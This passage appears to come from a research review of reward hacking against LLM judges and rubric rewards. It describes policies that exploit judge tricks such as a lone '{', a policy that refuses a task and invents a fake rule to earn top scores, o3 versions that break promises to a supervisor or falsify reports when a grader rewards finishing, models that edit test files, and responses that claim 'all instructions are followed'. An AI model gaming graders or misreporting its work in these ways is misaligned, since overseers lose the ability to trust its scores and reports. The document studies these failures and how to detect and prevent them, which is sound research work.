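CHERRL shows what a policy does with a flaw of a given size, but it cannot show how common or large such flaws are in real judges. The researchers chose a bonus equal to half of the clean score's range and added it whenever the biased judge detected the feature. A real judge's bias toward self-praise might add a tenth as much, or appear only on some prompts. The smallest bonus they tried was 0.3. Each run also had only one planted bias, while real judges have several at once.

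The same caution applies to planted flaws in coding environments. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the researchers let a model edit the program that scores its code. They say this makes hacking easy to observe but is not how production systems are usually set up, since restricting the model's permissions would be a simpler fix.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, started from flaws that judges already have. They tested seven LLM judges, which decide whether an answer to a math problem matches the correct one, on 14 tricks from earlier research, such as answering with a lone "{" or with only the words "Thought process:". A rule-based checker, which played no part in the reward, determined whether answers were actually correct. One judge accepted "{" as correct on 85% of problems, while another accepted no trick on more than 0.4%.

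Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their starting policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found only 19 that used any of the tricks. In control runs of 300 steps, the policy never exploited the judge. To study exploitation, they had to teach the policy the tricks by fine-tuning it on examples that included them at chosen rates.

They then predicted which trick would take over by multiplying how often the policy used each trick by how often the judge accepted it. If a policy uses a trick in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 responses contains about six undeserved rewards. In the main experiments, the policy exploited a trick in 12 runs, and each time the first trick to take over was the one with the highest product. The trick with the highest acceptance rate was the first to take over in 6 of the 12 runs, and the trick the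 policy used most often was the first in 2. Tricks that began with fewer than about 1.9 undeserved rewards per step never took over.

All 12 of these runs used hard problems. The policy solved few of them without tricks, so a trick that the grader accepted scored higher than most of its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy problems. Adding a grader to difficult tasks may therefore be riskier than adding it to easy ones.

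Lyu and colleagues also report two results relevant to choosing and repairing judges. They compared two related judges, one with 98% accuracy and the other with 93%, using the same starting policies. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept "{" and "Thought process:" far more often. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule blocking the winning trick, another trick took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

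In the main experiments, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained tricks, far more than a developer would allow by accident. Six further runs used only 3% to 4%, and the prediction was right in all six. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions from a stronger model, and 1.2% of those solutions turned out to contain hacks that nobody had asked for. Even this small share was enough to produce severe hacking once reinforcement learning began.

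Random errors do much less harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) made a test-based grader wrong at random. When the grader passed 5% of bad solutions and failed 5% of good ones, the policy's best score on the real tests was 0.892. With both rates at 30%, the score was still 0.869. With both at 50%, which makes the grader a coin toss, it was 0.781. Most of these figures come from one run each, but a review of such experiments, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), also concludes that the damage depends less on how often a grader is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The review adds that random errors can still lower the final result when the training budget is fixed.

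### A strong model as the true standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to hack. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and defined its scores, from 0 to 9, as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some models gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then practiced scoring through reinforcement learning.

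Each of these smaller models served as the training judge for policies built on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the policies ended up with a near-maximum score from their own training judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b differed sharply.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 = perfect) | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then collapses |
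| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then collapses |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Falls in a similar way |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Falls |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

The policies hacked every judge that did not reason, at all four sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although their scores from gpt-oss-120b took longer to fall with larger judges. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b made the 14B judge more accurate but did not prevent the hacking. A 1.7B judge with reasoning did somewhat better than one without, but the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b still fell.

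Agreement with the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, poorly predicted these outcomes. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with it more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet only training against the reasoning judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly.

The researchers read the policies' responses and found that one policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge was fooling gpt-oss-120b, although those numbers make long reasoning look like the solution. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, saying that platform rules forbid writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a comment praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers found the same strategy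 in all 100 of the policy's responses that they examined.

The policy had learned to fool a judge it never trained against. Its scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests it found the strategy late. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn about this kind of response did not help. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The policy, which was built on Llama-3.1-8B, beat the baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing on that benchmark and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Policies built on the other two models did not do as well there.

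The small judges probably picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, since judges that learned to reason without imitating it produced policies that could fool only the training judge. If so, comparing a training judge with a stronger reference judge can miss false credit whenever the two share a weakness. Here both scores were high, and only reading the responses revealed the problem. Because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models, the experiment doesn't show how well a judge from another developer would have done.

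### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The policies in these experiments learned specific tricks. The more general strategy of reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs about the grader.

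Researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The more closely each copy's code matched what its documents said the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking they judged the model to be.

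The documents have to contrast the grader's preference with another party's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models often assumed that other parties shared it. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognize this as a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They tested three coding-style choices where neither option is better. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. The results changed much less across versions when the conflict was between two other parties. The trend toward following the grader was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

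They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the work without it. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
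|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it more honest than the early version. A second task, where the model can succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. A grader for honesty might therefore have a large effect on such a model. But the researchers warn that this honesty could disappear if the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

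The o3 results come from one training run, and the method isn't fully reliable. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party for all three versions on short Python problems, but on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to apply what the documents taught it.

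A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average effect of the grader's supposed preference for list comprehensions or loops was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

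## Rubric training checked by judges outside the training loop

Several groups have used outside judges to check ordinary rubric training, where nobody has planted a flaw. Their results differ a great deal between mathematics, medicine and science.

### What a rubric adds to an LLM judge

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with simpler ways of using an LLM judge. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge in the main runs. In the simplest version, it scored each response from 1 to 10 with no guidance. In another, it also saw a reference answer. In the rubric versions, it saw a list of criteria for that prompt, which GPT-4o or o3-mini had written with access to the reference answer. It then either marked each criterion separately or gave one overall score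 from 1 to 10.

A single score based on the whole rubric worked best. Compared with unguided scoring, it raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The lead over scoring with a reference answer was small, but it was larger in another set of runs that trained on some of HealthBench's prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

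| What the training judge saw | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Even a rubric written without a reference answer improved on unguided scoring by eight points. Rubrics also helped a weaker judge more than a stronger one. The rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the training judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% when GPT-4o-mini was.

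The HealthBench result is weakened by the choice of grader, because in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini both judged the policy during training and graded its test answers. The physicians' criteria were new to the policy, but a policy that had learned to get undeserved credit from GPT-4o-mini could still have scored well by doing so. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more reliable, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

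*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based evaluation, reports a smaller gain from training when a different judge graded the responses. With the training judge, the average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. With a judge from another company, which graded fresh responses from the models before and after training, the average rose from 0.772 to 0.795 and perfect scores from 25 to 26. Some of the difference may be chance, since the two judges did not grade the same responses.

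Gunjal and colleagues also found that removing the pitfall criteria, which are supposed to discourage mistakes, left the policy's score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes matter. The pitfalls' wording may also have contributed. The instructions for medical rubrics required every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In a sample rubric about a patient with severely acidic blood, the pitfall is failing to mention the danger of correcting the acidity too fast. Penalizing that omission in effect rewards the model for including the warning.

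### Rewarding sound reasoning in mathematics

In mathematics, checking only the final answer rewards any solution that ends in the right number, even if the reasoning is unsound. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators read solutions from a model trained on final answers alone. The annotators found six ways that unsound work reached a correct answer. In some solutions, the model tested a few cases and declared a general rule. In others, it divided by a variable without checking that it wasn't zero, or reached the answer by numerical luck, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

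The researchers worried most about the "miracle step", where invalid work suddenly gives way to the correct result. For example, a solution may derive *x* = −827 from a wrong equation and then state on the next line that *x* = 73. Memory is a likely source of these correct results. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other unsound solutions.

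To reward the reasoning itself, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each problem and grade a large set of solutions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those grades and used it as the training judge. Two policies started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. One received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, while the other received the rubric score.

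Both policies attempted each problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination 1,024 times. The policy trained on answers produced at least one correct answer on 57.9% of problems, but at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. Although its reward didn't check answers separately, the policy trained on rubrics did better on both measures, with 83.9% and 62.6%.

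Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected conditions, such as the possible division by zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. They excluded solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score from these counts, reasoning that a rubric reward couldn't have corrected them. The counts may therefore make the change look cleaner than it was. The exclusion doesn't affect the 62.6% figure.

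Gemini judged which solutions were sound, but it had also written the rubrics and assigned the grades behind the reward. This overlap would be a serious problem without the human check. Annotators reviewed 859 solutions and agreed with Gemini on 88.4% of those from the rubric-trained policy and 87.9% of those from the policy trained on answers. Gemini had passed only nine of the 304 solutions that the annotators found unsound, and eight of those nine came from the policy trained on answers. Any bias in Gemini's judgments therefore doesn't seem to have favored the rubric-trained policy.

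This comes close to restoration, since human readers confirmed the outside judge's findings and correct answers did not decline. It happened even though 17.6% of the solutions that the training judge scored 10 out of 10 were unsound. The experiment does not show whether the rubrics deserve the credit. Gemini is much stronger than the policy and might have produced the improvement without them, but Mang and colleagues could not afford a run in which it graded solutions directly, without rubrics. Mathematics is also a favorable case, because a strong model can check each step of a solution against fixed rules.

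### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, returned to medicine and science to find out how much of a rising rubric score reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. For each subject they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, keeping all other settings the same. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

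Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion counted as newly credited if the training judge marked it met and had not done so 25 steps earlier. The new credit counted as incorrect if all three panel members said that the criterion was not met. The exploitation rate is then

(weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

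If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and the panel unanimously rejects four of them and splits on another, the exploitation rate is 40%. The split criterion is not included because a credit counts as exploitation only when every panel member rejects it. The measure therefore tends to underestimate exploitation.

| Subject | Training judge | Criteria wrongly marked met before training | Exploitation rate during training |
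|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, a judge wrongly passed about one in ten of all criteria before training, but nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave during training was false. The second figure covers only the criteria that the policy had newly gained, but it is the better guide to what the policy is learning because training acts on those gains.

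A rising exploitation rate can have two causes. The policy may be getting better at fooling the judge, or it may be running out of real improvements, so that the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit. The panel's scores help distinguish the two. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then drifted down to 0.36, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Most of the late increase in reward must therefore have been false credit.

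HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, show the same rise and fall. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The weak judge's policy still finished well above its starting point on a benchmark graded by a different model, which suggests that at least part of the improvement Gunjal and colleagues measured with GPT-4o-mini was real.

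Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the larger policies did not rely any less on the judge's mistakes.

### Three kinds of judge error

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge gave credit and every judge on the panel refused it. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence why the training judge had failed in each case, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are invented and involve a patient who asks about taking ibuprofen for back pain.

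- **Accepting part of a requirement (36.0%).** The criterion asks the response to recommend taking ibuprofen with food and to warn about black stools. The response mentions only food, and the judge marks the criterion met.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The criterion asks for a statement that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. The response tells people with kidney disease to see a doctor first. The judge infers the rest.
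- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The criterion asks for the daily limit without a prescription, 1,200 mg. The response tells the patient to stay within the recommended dose, and the judge accepts it because it is about dosage.

The most common error occurred even though the grading instructions told every judge to mark a criterion met only if all of its parts were met. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error made up nearly the same shares of each judge's total, in both subjects and throughout training.

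That stability suggests that these policies may not have discovered any trick, unlike the policies in CHERRL that exploited planted phrases. They wrote more text on the right topics, and a lenient judge gave them credit for some of it. Such leniency is hard to remove by choosing a better model, because most judges have trouble with the same cases. In *Checking the Checkers*, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between about 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where guessing would score 50%.

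### Detecting when progress has stopped

Running three frontier models over every criterion is expensive, and a developer may not have a stronger judge than the one already in use. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its context.

1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts.
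2. They compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those responses when it can see the rubric.
3. They compute the same average for the same responses when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. They subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes about as likely to write these responses without the rubric as with it.

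The measure works because the panel scores the policy's answers much higher when the policy can read the rubric. Before training, its medical answers scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Throughout the run with the weak judge, answers written with the rubric scored between 0.75 and 0.83, so they were a steady target.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score did not show this peak, since it was highest at or near the end of every run. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at all three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score. Stopping when the training score peaked would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so training too long did only modest harm by the panel's rubric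 scores.

But the gap uses answers written to the rubric as the ideal. If the rubric is poor, the policy can keep approaching that ideal while its answers get worse. Something like this happened in the medical run with the strong judge, where the gap kept closing until the end.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

In that run the training judge and the panel agreed closely about which criteria the policy met, so false credit was limited. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel's three models compare the trained policy with the original on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

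The reversal often occurred on the same question. On 432 prompts, a majority of the judges picked a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of those, they chose the trained policy when they saw the rubric and the original when they didn't. The judges also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Original | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
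| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This is displacement, because the answers really did cover more of the rubrics' criteria but also became longer, less focused and less accurate. The pattern appeared with all three judges, so it doesn't come from one model's preferences.

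A stronger training judge reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, which cover all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong judge, where quality fell least, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

### Do rubrics reward saying more?

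Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the rubrics give too much credit for including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of writing, held 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer contains but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

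Training changed the policy in the way one would expect from this imbalance. The share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a policy can achieve by adding a standard sentence about consulting a doctor. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

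The policy answers without the rubric during training, which probably adds to the pressure. Its score of 0.75 with the rubric provided indicates that it could already meet most criteria when given them. Without the rubric, it can improve its chance of meeting them by mentioning more things, and these rubrics deduct little for things that match no criterion.

To see how these changes were related, the researchers compared responses to the same prompt at eight points in training. Pooling all prompts would have been misleading, because hard questions produce both lower rubric scores and more mistakes. Within a prompt, meeting more inclusion criteria correlated with longer responses (0.53), more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong (−0.01). The extra errors, which a patient would still read, seem to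 come from responses making more claims rather than from each claim being less reliable.

This evidence doesn't establish that the imbalance caused the decline. Length, rubric scores and the number of claims all grew over the same training steps, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others. All the rubrics were also lopsided in the same way. A causal test would have to vary the balance between runs and hold everything else fixed, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as the next step.

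Their HealthBench results don't fill this gap. Only 76.1% of the rubric weight there goes to inclusion, and overall quality dropped less, by 0.24 points. The researchers describe the smaller effects as consistent with the better balance. But they tested the same policy, trained on RubricHub's lopsided rubrics, and the judges who rated quality saw no rubric, so HealthBench's balance cannot have influenced the policy or the judges. More likely explanations are the different questions and the shorter answers they drew, which averaged 3,444 characters by the end.

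*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the incentive more directly, by editing answers and recording how the rubric reward changes. In 300 medical answers from an untrained model, naming an extra relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore lose its main recommendation, gain a medical term and still score higher. These edits show which changes the reward favors, whereas the correlations show only what happened while the policy was training on it.

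Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, the paper attributes the problem more to adding up separate criteria than to the choice of criteria. It also finds that length alone is not the problem. A policy whose answers were 42% shorter scored 27.1 on the held-out physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the ordinary rubric-trained policy and 54.1 for the untrained model.

### How far to trust the outside judges

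Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges are all language models. They checked the panel's verdicts against those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on the criteria that experts marked as met and on those they marked as not met. A perfect score is 100. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

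The strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2 and 80.1 against the experts' labels, about the same as the panel checking it, so there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been deserved. The weak judge's results are more reliable, since it agreed less with the experts and its exploitation rate rose during training.

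A panel can also agree and be wrong, because a policy can learn to fool strong judges, as one did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. *Rubric Dropout* warns that its stronger judge is not ground truth.

Judges without a rubric are not neutral either. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims and to score a response that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it also describes the fault the researchers suspected, so the 78.4% preference partly reflects the judges' instructions. A reader who wants every possibility mentioned might prefer the longer answers.

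Each of their settings had only one training run. Their confidence intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of test prompts, but a run with a different random seed might have given different results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly makes up for this by using three seeds per method, newer Qwen3 policies and a different training judge. It also had two models choose, without a rubric, between answers from the trained and untrained policies. The table leaves out ties and cases where a judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places.

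| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Rubric training improved writing according to both judges, and probably dialogue too, so the reversal does not occur with all rubric training. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained policy, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had. Results on the physicians' criteria also favor the untrained policy. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria for that case, one of which is that the advice to seek care must not get lost in the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied these criteria, and its agreement with physicians' own verdicts was 0.62, only slightly below the average physician's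 0.65.

The medical decline also came early. In a repeat of the training, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8, so stopping at a later peak to limit false credit would not have prevented the decline. In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained policy and the other almost always preferred the original, so a developer's conclusion depends on which judge they believe.

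## Experiments that change the rubric to prevent gaming

A stronger training judge reduces false credit but doesn't eliminate it, and it can't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Several groups have therefore tried changing the rubric itself, either before or during training. As with fixed rubrics, the results that matter come from judges and tests not used in training.

### A run with a fixed rubric

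*Rubric Dropout* starts from an ordinary training run in which every criterion counts at every step. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on medical prompts from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult prompts from HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each scored every answer. The reference judge costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

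Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the reference score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points, which suggests that the policy was learning what GPT-4o-mini would accept. If the judge had simply overscored by a constant amount, the gap would have stayed the same.

The decline in science was steeper. On 368 ResearchQA benchmark questions not used in training, the reference score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

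### Dropping criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, a shortcut pays at every step. A policy that opens each answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on thousands of prompts, whatever the rest of the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* makes that payment irregular. At each step it leaves a random fraction *f* of the criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three:

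reward = Σ *m*ⱼ*w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *m*ⱼ*w*ⱼ

The only addition to the usual rubric formula is *m*ⱼ, which is 1 if criterion *j* counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. Tests of the trained policy always use the full rubric.

All responses to a prompt share the same selection of criteria. In the booking example, leaving out the commit-message criterion gives the short fix a score of 2.6 / 2.6, or 1.00. Leaving out the criterion about the faulty function gives it 1.6 / 1.9, or 0.84. If each response had its own selection, two identical short fixes could receive these two scores, and GRPO would treat one as better than the other. Sharing the selection also makes the denominator the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO standardizes the rewards.

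Averaged over many selections, dropout shrinks all the reward differences between responses by the same factor, so the reward still favors the same responses. It also adds noise. Before standardization, the variance of that noise is *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *w*ⱼ²δⱼ², where δⱼ is how far a response's result on criterion *j* is from the group's average. Suppose half the criteria drop out and a response leads its group by 1 point. The variance is 0.25 if the whole lead comes from one criterion, but only 0.025 if ten criteria contribute 0.1 points each. The reward for a trick that satisfies a single criterion is therefore much less reliable than the reward for an answer that is better on many criteria.

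The researchers offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism. If it is right, dropout should slow exploitation without stopping it, because the trick still increases reward on average. The results fit this. The table shows the reference judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline begins.

| Subject and policy size | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
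|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The clearest gain was in science with the 8B model, where dropping half the criteria raised the score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. That run still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the run that kept all the criteria. GPT-4o-mini still gave false credit on 29.5% of criteria, down from 37.3%. The run with dropped criteria stayed ahead when the researchers extended both runs to two full passes through the data.

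Much of the science gain came from criteria that require analysis. At step 600, the reference judge marked 41.9% of comparison criteria as met for the untreated policy and 55.9% for the treated one. For criteria that require examples, the shares were 59.5% and 63.4%.

A developer who could recognize the peak would do better to stop training there than to use dropout. The science policy trained without dropout reached 67.5% near step 200, while the one trained with it was down to about 53% by step 600. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has no reference judge and so doesn't know when to stop.

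The medical gains are less certain. The researchers twice ran the 4B medical setting with half the criteria dropped, and the late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The second is no better than the untreated run's 23.2%. The 3.1-point difference between these two runs is larger than every medical gain in the table, and the other settings had only one run each.

### Near-duplicate criteria and reweighting

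Random dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same content. One medical rubric in *Rubric Dropout* concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its criteria cover the upper age limit: one requires the answer to say that the injury is rarer after age 5, another requires it to explain why, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time, so at least one usually remains to reward the same content.

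Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training, then keeps or drops each group as a unit. A group of three criteria, for example, is dropped together half the time. Block dropout had a higher late reference score than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point difference comes from the 4B medical setting, which had two runs of each kind, and averaging them reduces it to less than a point. The consistent direction across settings is therefore better evidence than the size of any one gain.

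Another option is to keep every criterion but change the weights. A method called POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the judge's verdicts vary most within a group of responses, because those criteria provide the policy with the most information about which responses are better. In the 8B medical setting, POW3R reached about the same peak as the untreated run, but its late reference score was lower (27.0% against 28.2%) and its rate of false credit was higher (42.2% against 40.4%).

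*Rubric Dropout* suggests a plausible reason. While a policy is learning a trick, some responses contain it and others don't, so the judge's verdicts vary and POW3R increases the trick's reward. *Chasing the Tail* recommends criteria that separate the best responses from one another, but a criterion can also separate responses because the judge makes mistakes on it. The test is weak evidence against POW3R because it was a single run, the difference was small, and the researchers used a simplified version of POW3R that doesn't smooth the weights over time or balance them between categories of criteria.

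### Adding criteria against known tricks

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) added rubric criteria against tricks the researchers had seen, whereas dropout leaves the rubric's wording unchanged. The researchers, mostly at Meta, were training a model to follow complicated instructions with a method called RIFL. In early runs, the policy wrote lines such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the training judge.

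RIFL adds two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd artifacts, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. RIFL gives a reward of 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a response that fails either new criterion gets no reward.

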